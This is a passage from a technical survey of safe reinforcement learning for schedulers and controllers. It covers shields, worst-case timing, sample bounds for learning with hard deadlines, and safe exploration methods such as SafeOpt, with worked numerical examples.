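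If a sensor's data has age A and the scheduler refreshes a fraction r of it, the age in the next slot is 1 + (1 − r)A. To stay within a limit D, the scheduler needs

r ≥ (A + 1 − D)/A

A sensor at age 3 with a limit of 3 needs a refresh of at least one third. The learner proposes how to divide the link, and a safety filter replaces that proposal with the nearest division that meets every sensor's requirement.

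Zhang and Mo simulated four sensors with limits of 6 to 9 slots on a link designed to lead learners into unsafe choices. Their scheduler missed no limits in ten runs of 1,000 slots, while the same kind of learner without the filter missed a limit in 41.3 percent of slots. Another method, which allows occasional misses as long as they don't accumulate too fast, missed a limit in 1.65 percent of slots, but the total age of its data was 7,950, against 20,075 for Zhang and Mo's scheduler. Eliminating the last few misses therefore made the data about two and a half times as old on average. The difference could be smaller on a link less likely to lead learners into unsafe choices.

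The guarantee depends on the viability condition that, in every slot, at least one division of the link keeps every sensor within its age limit. The scheduler doesn't ensure this, because its safety check covers only the next slot. Suppose two sensors both have a limit of 3 and currently have ages 3 and 1.5. On a perfect link, giving one third of the capacity to the sensor at age 3 and two thirds to the sensor at age 1.5 keeps both ages unchanged, so the check permits it. If the link then drops to 30 percent of its capacity for one slot, the first sensor reaches 3.1 even if it gets the whole link. Splitting the link equally over the preceding slots would have held both ages at 2, and the bad slot would have raised them only to 2.7.

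The time-left rule avoids this trap because it checks the whole way to the goal. A scheduler could similarly plan for the worst link quality over several slots, but it would then have fewer divisions to choose from. When no permitted division exists, Zhang and Mo suggest raising an alarm and choosing the division with the smallest overrun, although their guarantee does not cover that case.

It also applies to a simplified model in which the scheduler can divide each slot arbitrarily finely. In that model, if two sensors are both at age 2 with a limit of 2, giving each half the link is enough to meet both limits. But if only one sensor can send a packet in each slot, the other will miss its limit.

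### When a worst-case time is wrong

A guarantee based on worst-case times fails if those times are underestimates. Suppose the deadline is 20 and the hop from i to x takes 12 units instead of the assumed maximum of 10. The packet has 8 units left and every link from x could take longer than that, so the rule permits nothing. The learner's published procedure does not specify what to do then. The direct link to t takes 10 units, so the packet would certainly be late. The forbidden route through z typically takes 2. After the guarantee fails, the best choice may therefore be a route that the rule was right to exclude while the guarantee held.

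Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, with their shield, a violation can occur only after the environment has departed from the model. The shield only has to work where the model is right, so their calculation counts any departure as a win for the controller, and the shield permits every action from then on. A designer should therefore add a check for departures from the model and a fallback for when one occurs.

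A generous deadline gives less protection than one might expect, because the learner can use all the spare time to explore. Suppose the deadline is 25 and the links i → x, x → y and y → t can each take 12 units instead of the 10 that the rule assumes. After a typical first hop of 4, the rule permits x → y, and the packet could arrive at 28.

To prevent this, the designer can reserve, say, 4 units and apply the rule as if the deadline were 21. If a packet has to use the reserve, it takes the route with the shortest worst-case time. The reserve covers an overrun of 2 units on each of two links, provided x → t takes no more than 12. But at the typical delays, the rule no longer permits the route through y, so each packet takes 14 units instead of 10.

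In Zhang and Mo's simulations, the scheduler without a reserve missed limits in 47 percent of slots when the link's actual division differed from the intended one by only 0.005. With a reserve large enough for the error, it missed none.

The worst-case time also depends on how engineers run the network. The IETF, which develops internet standards, says a network can guarantee a maximum delay only if it reserves resources for the traffic, its queues behave predictably, and each sender has a limit on how fast it transmits. If a faulty device exceeds its limit and nothing stops it, the worst-case times for other packets may no longer hold.

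### When the worst-case times are too cautious

Engineers can make a worst-case time safer by raising it, but this leaves the learner fewer permitted actions. With a deadline of 20, raising the worst-case time for i → x from 10 to 11 would leave no permitted route. With a deadline of 30, lowering the worst-case times for x → z and z → t from 15 to 13 each would permit the route through z when the first hop takes its typical time. Packets would then take 6 units instead of 10.

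Baruah describes guaranteed delay limits as usually very conservative, and Agrawal and colleagues say they have become much more conservative as systems have grown more complex. For example, the route from x through z typically takes 2 units, but the rule has to allow for 30.

The learner can't correct an overcautious limit by itself. If the rule never permits a link, the learner collects no data on it. Even if the learner can test the link with packets that have no deadline, a long run of fast crossings doesn't establish the worst case, just as five trials without a fall didn't prove the four-legged robot safe.

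Engineers can lower the limit by changing the system, for instance by reserving capacity on the link. They can also send packets earlier, which gives the learner more time. If occasional lateness is acceptable, they can replace the worst-case times with delays that each link exceeds at most once in 1,000 crossings. A packet that crosses three links then has at most a 0.3 percent chance of exceeding one of these delays. The rule works the same way with these shorter times but no longer guarantees that every packet arrives on time.

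## Checking that enough can be learned without missing a deadline

A learner can meet every deadline and still learn too little, because its shield may block some actions entirely or permit them so rarely that data come too slowly to be useful. Before the system starts, the designer has to check whether the learner can learn enough from the permitted actions, and how long that would take.

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to check that a scheduler can learn enough without missing a deadline when several tasks share a processor. The scheduler is the program that decides which task runs next, and it has to learn how long the tasks' jobs tend to take.

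### Hard and soft tasks on one processor

Time passes in ticks. Each task sends the processor one job after another, and at every tick the scheduler runs one waiting job or leaves the processor idle. It can pause a job and resume it later. Each job has a deadline a fixed number of ticks after it arrives, and the task's next job never arrives before that deadline. A hard task must finish every job on time. A soft task may finish jobs late, but each late job adds a fixed penalty. On a drone, for instance, motor control would be a hard task and compressing camera images a soft one. The scheduler must meet every hard deadline and, within that limit, keep the average penalty per tick low.

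The scheduler starts with a list of the deadlines, the possible running times and the possible gaps between jobs. It doesn't know how likely each running time or gap is, so running a soft job is a form of exploration. These probabilities affect only the cost. The scheduler can meet the hard deadlines from the first tick because it needs only the possible times to do so.

In a small example, a hard job takes 1 tick, and a soft job takes 1 tick with probability 0.4 and 2 ticks otherwise. Both arrive every 3 ticks with a deadline of 2, and a late soft job incurs a penalty of 10. The hard job needs one of the two ticks before the deadline, so the soft job gets the other and is late whenever it needs two. The average penalty is 0.6 × 10 / 3 = 2 per tick. Giving the soft job both ticks would avoid the penalty but make the hard job miss its deadline.

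The safe region consists of the reachable states from which the scheduler can still meet every hard deadline, however long the jobs take and whenever new ones arrive. The most general safe scheduler is the shield that permits every choice that stays inside this region. In the small example, it lets either job run first, but if the soft job runs first, the hard job must run in the second tick.

Computing the safe region can take too long when there are many tasks. A simpler rule is earliest deadline first (EDF), which always runs the job whose deadline is nearest. On a single processor, EDF meets every deadline if any schedule can. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use EDF for the hard jobs and run soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting.

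This version of EDF is safe but can be needlessly strict. Suppose a hard job and a soft job always arrive together and each takes 1 tick, with the hard job due in 4 ticks and the soft job in 1. EDF runs the hard job first, so the soft job is always late and the scheduler never observes one finishing. The most general safe scheduler can run the soft job first and finish both on time.

### How many samples are enough

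A PAC guarantee here means that every estimated probability is within ε of the true one, except with a probability of at most γ. For a running time with r possible values, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that this many samples are enough:

r · ⌈(ln 2r − ln γ) / (2ε²)⌉

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With two possible running times and ε = γ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,754 samples.

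The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. After m independent samples, the observed frequency of any one value is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). If this probability is at most γ/r for each of the r values, the chance that any of them is off is at most γ. Solving for m gives the part in half-brackets, which is 877 in this case. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues then multiply by r, as if each value needed its own samples. This is more than necessary, because the same 877 can be used for every value.

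Improving accuracy takes far more samples than improving confidence. Halving ε to 0.025 raises the number of samples from 1,754 to 7,012, while cutting γ to a tenth raises it only to 2,674. The formula requires every possible value to have a probability above ε, since a rarer one might not turn up in the samples. It also assumes that the samples are independent and the probabilities stay the same. If jobs run more slowly as the processor heats up, samples taken while it was cold will be misleading.

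Good estimates are only a means to a good schedule, and a guarantee for the schedule is much more expensive. To bring its average cost within β of the optimum, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues require

ε ≤ βp / (8N + βp)

where p is the smallest probability in the system and N is the number of states in which the scheduler has to choose. With N = 10,000, p = 0.4 and β = 0.1, ε can be at most about 0.0000005. The sample formula then gives about 17.5 trillion samples for a single running time.

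In practice, far fewer were enough. In his thesis, *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Advice*, Chakraborty (2023) reports on a system with one hard and three soft tasks. After a few hundred ticks of sampling, the best schedule for the learned probabilities was also the best for the real ones. Some shorter runs had not yet included every possible running time. The bound is clearly very loose for a system like this, but a designer who stops after a few hundred ticks is relying on a good experimental result without a guarantee.

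Researchers can also prove a limit on how much a learner loses while learning. Zhang and Mo bound their wireless scheduler's regret, which is its total loss compared with a benchmark chosen in hindsight. The bound grows with the square root of the number of time slots, so with 100 times as many slots, the bound on average regret per slot falls to a tenth. An operator can use this to work out how quickly performance must improve, but not how accurate any particular estimate is.

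### When a safe schedule yields no data

With soft tasks alone, the scheduler can always collect enough samples. It runs one task's jobs to completion until it has enough samples, letting other tasks run late, and then moves on to the next task. It can also collect enough samples from hard tasks, because every safe schedule finishes all their jobs. Sampling is difficult only for soft tasks that share the processor with hard ones.

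Meeting every hard deadline is necessary for safe learning, but not sufficient. Suppose a hard job arrives every 3 ticks, takes 2 ticks to run and must finish within 2 ticks of arriving. A soft job always arrives with it and has the same deadline. The scheduler can meet every hard deadline, but only by giving the hard job both ticks. The soft job therefore never runs before its deadline, and the scheduler never learns how long it takes.

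Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore add a condition they call "good for sampling". For each soft task, the safe region must contain at least one state in which a new job arrives and the scheduler can be certain of finishing it on time, however long it takes, without risking a hard deadline. The scheduler chooses at random among the safe options until it reaches such a state, then runs the job to the end and records how long it took.

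The system will eventually reach the state it needs for each sample, because from every state in the safe region, some sequence of safe choices and possible arrivals leads back to the starting state. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, so the system may wait an extremely long time for each sample.

A stronger condition, "good for efficient sampling", limits how long the scheduler must wait before it can safely sample each soft task. For each soft task, there must be states from which the scheduler can finish all future jobs of that task and of the hard tasks on time. The scheduler must also be able to reach one of these states safely from anywhere in the safe region within K ticks, where K grows only polynomially with the size of the task system. It then needs at most T + F(T + K) ticks to learn everything, where F is the number of soft tasks and T is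 a bound on the time for one round of sampling. With three soft tasks, that is 4T + 3K.

A designer can check both conditions before the system runs any jobs, because they depend on the deadlines and the possible times, not on the probabilities. The check takes time polynomial in the size of the safe region, so it may still be impractical for a large task system.

### One guaranteed full run every 12 ticks

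Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give an example that meets the first condition but not the second. The hard task's jobs take 2 ticks, have a deadline of 2 and arrive every 4 ticks, so each must start immediately and run without a pause. The soft task's jobs take 1 or 2 ticks, also have a deadline of 2, and arrive every 3 ticks. The arrival pattern repeats every 12 ticks.

| Soft job arrives at | Its deadline | Hard job running in that time | Ticks left for the soft job |
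|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 2 | from 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | from 4 to 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | none | 2 |
| 9 | 11 | from 8 to 10 | 1 |

Only the job that arrives at tick 6 is sure to have time for a full run. Without the hard task, the scheduler could complete a soft job every 3 ticks and collect 1,754 samples in about 5,300 ticks. With the hard task, it is guaranteed only one full run every 12 ticks and needs about 21,000 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, the hard deadlines add 16 seconds to the learning time. If a tick is a minute, learning takes about 15 days instead of less than four.

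The rule behind these figures wastes information because it counts a sample only when the scheduler can run the job to completion. The jobs that arrive at 3 and 9 get one tick each. If a job finishes in that tick, its length is 1, and otherwise it is 2. Counting these jobs gives three samples every 12 ticks and cuts the learning time to about 7,000 ticks.

The scheduler has to count the unfinished jobs too. Suppose 40 percent of the soft jobs are short, as in Chakraborty's version of the example. If the scheduler logged only the jobs that finished, it would record all the short jobs that arrive at 3 and 9 and none of the long jobs that arrive at those times. About 67 percent of the jobs in its log would be short.

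Running a job after its deadline can also be worthwhile, because the scheduler can still learn its length. The job that arrives at 0 gets no time before its deadline, but the processor is idle from tick 2 to tick 3, and one tick is enough to tell a short job from a long one. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' model drops a soft job at its deadline, but a designer could let this one continue until its successor arrives. The scheduler would then learn from all four jobs and again need only about 5,300 ticks. With more than two possible lengths, the scheduler would learn less from an interrupted job, since "longer than 1 tick" could mean 2 or 3.

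### From learned probabilities to a schedule

Once the scheduler has learned the probabilities, it still has to work out how to schedule the tasks. Geeraerts, Guha and Raskin (2018) showed in *Safe and Optimal Scheduling for Hard and Soft Tasks* that this problem is computationally hard even when the probabilities are known. In Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' experiments, Storm, a program that computes the exact optimum, ran out of time on the larger systems.

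They therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and picks the choice that does best on average. They compared it with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the value of each action by trial and error. They ran each method in three versions. One could make any choice but received a very large penalty when a hard job was late. The other two had a shield, which was the most general safe scheduler in one and EDF in the other.

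The table gives the average cost per tick over 600 ticks for the eight systems with hard tasks. "All safe" means the shield was the most general safe scheduler.

| Hard + soft tasks | Optimum | Tree search, all safe | Tree search, EDF | Q-learning, all safe | Q-learning, EDF | Q-learning, penalty only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 + 2, fixed arrivals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 1 + 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
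| 1 + 3 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 | missed |
| 2 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3 | missed |
| 2 + 5 | – | 1.93 | 2.14 | 2.39 | 2.48 | missed |
| 3 + 6 | – | 2.88 | 2.97 | 3.42 | 3.47 | missed |
| 2 + 10 | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 1.6 | missed |
| 4 + 12 | – | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.68 | 2.87 | missed |

Deep Q-learning with only a penalty missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems. In the other two, it had a higher cost than either shielded version. Tree search with only a penalty missed no hard deadline in the tests, but had a higher cost than the shielded versions in every system. 600 ticks without a miss are only weak evidence of safety, as are the four-legged robot's five trials without a fall.

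EDF usually did slightly worse than the most general safe scheduler. The difference was small in the largest systems, where the safe region is hardest to compute, so EDF is a sensible choice there. Among the shielded versions, tree search did much better than deep Q-learning when there were many tasks. The small differences in the upper rows may be due to chance, because each figure covers only 600 ticks.

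The comparison favours tree search in one respect, because it had far more time for each decision. At every tick, it looked 30 ticks ahead, explored 500 possible situations and ran 100 simulations from each. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues say that "this computation" took 1 to 4 minutes on a laptop. This comes directly after they describe the search at a single step, so the figure appears to cover one decision. If so, a test of 600 ticks would take 10 to 40 hours, and a processor with a tick of one millisecond would have to wait at least 60,000 ticks for each choice. The researchers expect better code and parallel computing to help substantially, but the search is still far too slow to control a real processor.

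*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes how to avoid the wait by training a neural network in advance to imitate a slower planner. In the game Pac-Man, the network chose its moves almost instantly and won 64 percent of its games, compared with 55 percent for a standard tree search. The network can still make mistakes that the planner would not, so it would need its own shield for hard deadlines.

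### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

A learner that maximises its average reward will risk a penalty for missing a deadline when the gain is large enough. Suppose the scheduler can gain a reward of 10 by delaying a hard job, which then misses its deadline with probability q. With a penalty of 1,000, the delay raises the average reward whenever q is below 1 percent. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold to 1 in 100,000, but the threshold stays above zero for any finite penalty.

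The learner also has to discover the risk. If a delay causes a missed deadline once in 100,000 times, 10,000 trials will probably contain no misses, and the size of the penalty makes no difference to a learner that has never incurred it.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a strong penalty did not keep an agent safe in two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent chose between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward. Trained with only a penalty, it took the risky road, and its final policy was unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes. In the second, it had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in, and 99.2 percent of episodes were unsafe. The frequent rewards had outweighed the penalties. With the paper's standard shield, the share of unsafe episodes was 0 on the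 roads and about 4 percent near the well, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12 and from 30.35 to 8.27, respectively.

An agent can do well at its task while still causing violations. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. When trained with a penalty but no shield, it reached a reasonable reward yet kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

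Lagrangian methods adjust the size of the penalty automatically, raising it while violations are above a set limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right value. But Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these methods still can't guarantee safety at any given moment, including during training.

Penalties and shields work well together. Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, trained a scheduler for a simulated computer with six AI chips. During training, the scheduler lost 30 points for each late hard job and 0.11 for each late soft job. Without a shield, or safety check, the trained scheduler met 99.8 percent of its hard deadlines. On a machine with 100 hard jobs a second, that would mean a miss about every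 five seconds. With the shield, it missed none. It met about 81.4 percent of its soft deadlines with or without the shield, because the penalty had taught it to propose plans that the shield seldom had to reject.

Engineers compute a reference schedule for the hard jobs in advance from worst-case times. Every 5 milliseconds, the learned scheduler proposes a plan for the next short period. The check accepts the plan only if it completes at least the hard work the reference schedule would have completed by then, meets the deadlines of the jobs it finishes, and lets the remaining work continue as in the reference schedule. Otherwise the computer follows the reference schedule for that period and discards the soft work in the rejected plan.

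The check may reject some safe plans, because an exact test for several processors would take too long. Adding up the work is not enough, because jobs can miss a deadline even when the processors have enough time in total. For example, three jobs of 6 ticks each need 18 ticks, and two processors have 20 ticks between them before a deadline of 10. But if each job must run on one processor without a pause, one processor would have to run two jobs, which takes 12 ticks.

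The learned scheduler needs about 38 microseconds for each plan, less than 1 percent of the 5-millisecond period, which makes it far more practical than a search that takes minutes. But Blanco and colleagues turn exploration off once the scheduler is in service, so it runs a frozen policy with a safety check. Their results support using a shield, but they don't show how much a scheduler could learn in service under hard deadlines.

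### When caution blocks the data

In the scheduling problem, the scheduler can compute the safe region without knowing any probabilities, but a shield that limits the probability of harm needs data to estimate that probability. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose probability of leading to an unsafe state is known only to be between 10 and 30 percent, when the limit is 20 percent. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the learner gets no data that could correct the estimate, as also happens when a worst-case time is overcautious.

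Researchers tested a shield that starts out cautious and is updated from the agent's experience every 1,000 episodes. Estimates with a PAC guarantee need more data than the alternatives, and they sometimes remained too imprecise for the shield to find any action that met the limit. Estimates without the guarantee became usable sooner in most of the tasks.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in the 5 percent of steps in which it explored at random, so that it would keep collecting data. When they confined these steps to actions the shield allowed, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five tasks it missed better ones. A machine with hard deadlines cannot be allowed to take random steps outside the shield.

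Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead start with data from earlier operation or a simulator. They use it to compute a range for each unknown probability, then build a shield that keeps the risk within its limit for every value in those ranges. The ranges contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence, and if they do, the limit holds from the learner's first action onward. More data narrows the ranges and lets the shield permit more actions, but someone has to collect the first batch safely by other means.

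## Setting how fast the permitted actions may expand

A shield requires advance knowledge of which actions are safe, or at least of the worst that each can do, and for many machines nobody has that knowledge. Engineers may know one controller setting that works and suspect that a better one exists, without knowing which settings are dangerous. The learner then has to extend its list of permitted actions as it collects measurements, and a deadline limits how far that list can grow.

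### Growing outwards from a safe setting

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a method called SafeOpt for this problem. It needs a score f(x) for each setting x, a limit h that the score must not fall below, and at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the measurements so far. For every setting, the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings the program has measured.
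2. It calculates a lower confidence bound, l(x) = μ(x) − bσ(x). This is a pessimistic estimate of the score, and a larger b makes it more pessimistic.
3. It permits a new setting x′ if some permitted setting x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the slope bound, the most the score can change per unit of distance.
4. It measures one of the permitted settings.

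A drone might have one adjustable controller setting, and its safety margin is how far its vibration stays below a limit. At the current setting, the drone measures a margin of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, so the true margin is at least 0.8. The engineers are sure that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. The drone may therefore change the setting by up to 0.8/2 = 0.4 units without exceeding the vibration limit.

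Each measurement takes 10 minutes and the mission allows 30, so the drone can take three steps. If every measurement shows the same margin, it ends 1.2 units from where it started. A better setting lies 2 units away, but reaching it would take five measurements, or 50 minutes.

Even a sensor with no uncertainty would increase each step only to 0.5 units, or 1.5 in total, which is not enough to reach the better setting. If the engineers could show that the slope never exceeds 1, each step would double to 0.8 and the drone could reach that setting after its third measurement. By then the mission would be over, so only the next flight would benefit.

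In practice the margin often shrinks on the way, and the steps shrink with it. If the margin falls by 0.4 per unit, the first three steps are 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, totalling just under 1 unit. After ten measurements the drone has covered about 1.8 units. It never reaches the setting at 2 units. That setting is safe, but the drone can't establish that with this sensor, because the margin there is 0.2, the same as the uncertainty.

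### Choosing what to measure

SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings near the edge of the permitted set that might let the set grow, then measures the one with the most uncertain score. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes how, in a mobile network, measuring at the edge can mean trying a setting with poorer coverage. Such a trial may bring no immediate benefit, which matters when there is time for only a few trials.

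Skipping these trials can leave the learner stuck. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the most promising permitted setting. They used 100 random test functions with 100 safe starting points each, and allowed 100 measurements per run. The simpler rule sometimes skipped poor settings near the limit, even though it needed to pass through them to reach better ones, and on average it ended further from the best reachable score than SafeOpt did.

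SafeOpt cannot cross a band of unsafe settings to reach better ones beyond it, however long it runs. Sui and colleagues therefore compare its result with the best setting it could reach safely. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tries meets the limit and it eventually finds one whose score is within ε of that best reachable setting's. This resembles a PAC guarantee but also covers safety during learning. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of measurements the proof requires.

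The guarantee covers only a setting's average score. If a setting's response times are normally distributed with a mean of 95 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10, it meets a 100-millisecond limit on average but misses it in about 31 percent of runs. A designer with a hard deadline must therefore lower the limit to allow for the largest possible variation before applying the rule.

The proof also requires a very large b. It sets b² = 2B + 300γ·ln³(t/δ), where B limits how irregular the score function can be, γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about it, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With B = γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 3, b is more than 140. If the drone's uncertainty of 0.2 represents two standard deviations, this b would raise it to about 14, and the drone could never leave its first setting.

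SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose each trial when only a few are practical. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), users of the common confidence-bound rule mostly fix the multiplier instead of setting it as the theory prescribes. A multiplier of 2 lets the drone move, but the proof no longer applies.

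### Finding unsafe actions by trying them

A learner that starts with no known safe action has to risk some harm to find one. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, asked how many unsafe trials such a learner needs. In their model, each action causes damage with a fixed but unknown probability. If no risk of damage is acceptable, the learner tries actions at random and drops each one the first time it causes damage. The learner never drops a safe action, and each unsafe action causes damage exactly once.

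Finding all of them can still take a long time. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, prove that the average number of trials is at most

(M + (K − M) ln(M + 1)) / p

for K actions, of which M are unsafe and cause damage with probability at least p. With ten actions, two of them unsafe, and p = 0.1, the bound is 108 trials. At 10 minutes each, that is 18 hours. With p = 0.01 it is 1,079 trials, or about a week. A 30-minute mission would probably end before the learner had found both unsafe actions.

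When some damage is acceptable, the program may discard some safe actions. A single accident no longer proves that an action is unsafe, so the program keeps a running statistical test for each action. Suppose an action may cause damage in at most 10 percent of trials. The designer chooses a slack, here 5 percentage points, and a tolerance for false alarms. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the program keeps on average at least 95 percent of the actions with a damage rate of 5 percent or less, and needs at most 146 trials on average to detect each unsafe action. Accepting 20 percent false alarms reduces that limit to 79 trials. Actions with damage rates between 5 and 10 percent are also acceptable, but the program is not guaranteed to keep them.

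Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, argue that a learner without a known safe action should explore boldly at the start. At each step, their algorithm LSVI-AE picks the action with the highest value of

Q − Z·max(ĝ, 0)

where Q is an optimistic estimate of future reward and ĝ is an optimistic estimate of how far the action exceeds the safety limit. The penalty Z is at least k in episode k. An unfamiliar action looks promising and possibly safe, so the learner tries it early and avoids it later if it turns out badly. Caution at the start would leave the learner ignorant of which actions are safe, and it would go on making mistakes for longer.

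Wei and colleagues prove that the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. They also prove that for any learner, there is an environment in which the expected total grows at least that fast. The total adds up the sizes of the breaches, so ten breaches of 0.1 count the same as one breach of 1, which makes the total a poor guide to how many accidents to expect.

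LSVI-AE ran for 1,000 episodes of 15 steps in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with hazards. It earned about as much reward as a learner with no safety limit and had a much lower violation cost. A standard penalty method learned little and still committed more violations than LSVI-AE.

Bold exploration is hardest to justify when time is short. Average regret per episode falls only gradually, as in Zhang and Mo's regret bound, so a learner that stops after nine episodes has made its early mistakes but gained little from them.

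### Expanding a set of policies

SafeOpt chooses one setting for a whole trial, whereas a reinforcement learner usually chooses many actions in sequence. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of expansion to whole policies. Its algorithm starts with at least one policy known to be safe and learns a model of how the system behaves. It permits a policy only if it stays within the safety limit under every model that still fits the data. During the expansion phase, the algorithm runs the permitted policy with the most uncertain outcome. It concentrates on reward only after that phase ends.

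As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs has an expected cost within the limit. This guarantee, too, is about averages. They also bound the number of episodes needed to get close to the best reachable policy. This bound grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The bound shows that learning finishes, but it is much too loose for planning a mission.

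In simulations with a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, ActSafe stayed within the safety limits during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the average prediction instead of a pessimistic one violated them. However, ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

Tasks with camera images need a neural network. According to As and colleagues, an untrained network cannot keep a system safe without prior knowledge, so they let the learner collect data for 200,000 steps before requiring it to be safe. A designer would have to collect this data in a simulator or under supervision.

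A safety critic, a learned function that estimates whether an action will lead to danger, needs data for the same reason. The learner rejects actions the critic rates as too risky, and a conservative critic deliberately overestimates the danger. Safety critics have produced strong results, including on real hardware, according to As and colleagues, who also describe a bound on the probability that an update produces an unsafe policy. A critic can handle far more complex policies than SafeOpt, but it can miss a danger unlike anything in its data.

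*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to the permitted set only if the learner can travel safely to it and back to the states it already knows, even though its movements are partly random. Without the return requirement, a robot could step onto a ledge that is safe to stand on but impossible to leave.

### Why the results are compatible

These theorems reach different conclusions about whether a learner can avoid harm mainly because they assume it knows different things at the start. If two of ten untested actions are unsafe and the learner cannot tell which, its first trial has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe under any method. SafeOpt and ActSafe avoid this risk by assuming a safe start and a limit on how quickly safety can change. Wei and colleagues likewise note that earlier methods could stay safe throughout learning because they began with known safe actions.

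Castellano and colleagues' finite number of unsafe trials is compatible with Wei and colleagues' total, which keeps growing, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Castellano and colleagues fix the list of actions and either the smallest damage rate or the slack. Wei and colleagues' lower bound has to hold for the hardest environment, which can contain actions that only just exceed the limit.

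Actions that exceed the safety limit only slightly are hard to detect. If measurements are noisy, an action that exceeds the limit by g takes roughly 1/g² trials to identify. Each trial adds g to the total violation, so the total is about 1/g. An excess of 0.1 takes about 100 trials and adds 10, while an excess of 0.01 takes about 10,000 trials and adds 100. With more episodes, the worst case can involve a smaller excess and therefore a larger total violation. Castellano and colleagues found that the number of trials is finite for any fixed excess.

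Establishing a safe starting point is therefore worth considerable effort when a system has a hard limit. Bold exploration suits a simulator or a system where early violations do little damage. The statistical tests suit a fixed list of actions where each failure does little harm, such as routes for packets that have no deadline.

### Trials and violations in recent experiments

Expanding the permitted actions is practical on hardware mainly when there are few settings to learn. The 2026 review covers 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization on real machines, not all of them with safety limits. According to the review, engineers can often keep a controller's structure fixed and tune fewer than ten numbers. Tens of experiments may then be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions.

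In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) report how long such learning took on an electric vehicle's heat pump. Their learner adjusted a target temperature for the refrigerant to make the heat pump more efficient while keeping the pressure after the compressor below 21 bar. It started from a safe target of 15 °C and took smaller steps as the pressure approached the limit. In each trial, it waited until the temperature had been steady for two minutes, then averaged the result over the next minute.

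| Method in simulation | Trials | Total time | Pressure limit |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Smaller steps near the limit | 18 | 1.5 hours | kept |
| Most uncertain target first | 22 | 1.83 hours | violated |
| Random targets | 25 | 2.08 hours | violated |

The safe learner stopped at 23.7 °C, within 1 bar of the pressure limit. The most efficient target was 24 °C, and targets above 25 °C were unsafe. Caution can save time when the unsafe region contains nothing useful, which probably partly explains why the safe learner was the fastest of the three methods as well as the safest. The other two searched up to 40 °C.

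Garg and colleagues then tried the method on a real vehicle on a test bench, first with the limit at 21 bar and then at 19 bar. Both times, the learner stayed within the limit and came within 2 percent of the best performance. It tried eight targets in the 21-bar test and explored less near the limit in the 19-bar test. The best target in these tests was well inside the safe range, so the learner did not have to go close to the limit to find it. The method also lacks a proof like SafeOpt's. The researchers shaped the step rule by trial and error, and they warn that steps that are too large can cause a violation.

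Two methods can have the same safety record but lose very different amounts of performance during the search. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) reports that no method that strictly enforced a safe set had a violation in five trials on aircraft fuselage assembly. The total performance lost during the search averaged 82.83 with the conventional version and 20.21 with a version that used quantum computation.

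Newer theory mostly changes how the learner calculates its uncertainty. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety at each iteration with a new kind of bound, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends safe Bayesian optimization to different types of measurement noise. Both still assume a safe starting setting.

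### When the slope or noise assumption is wrong

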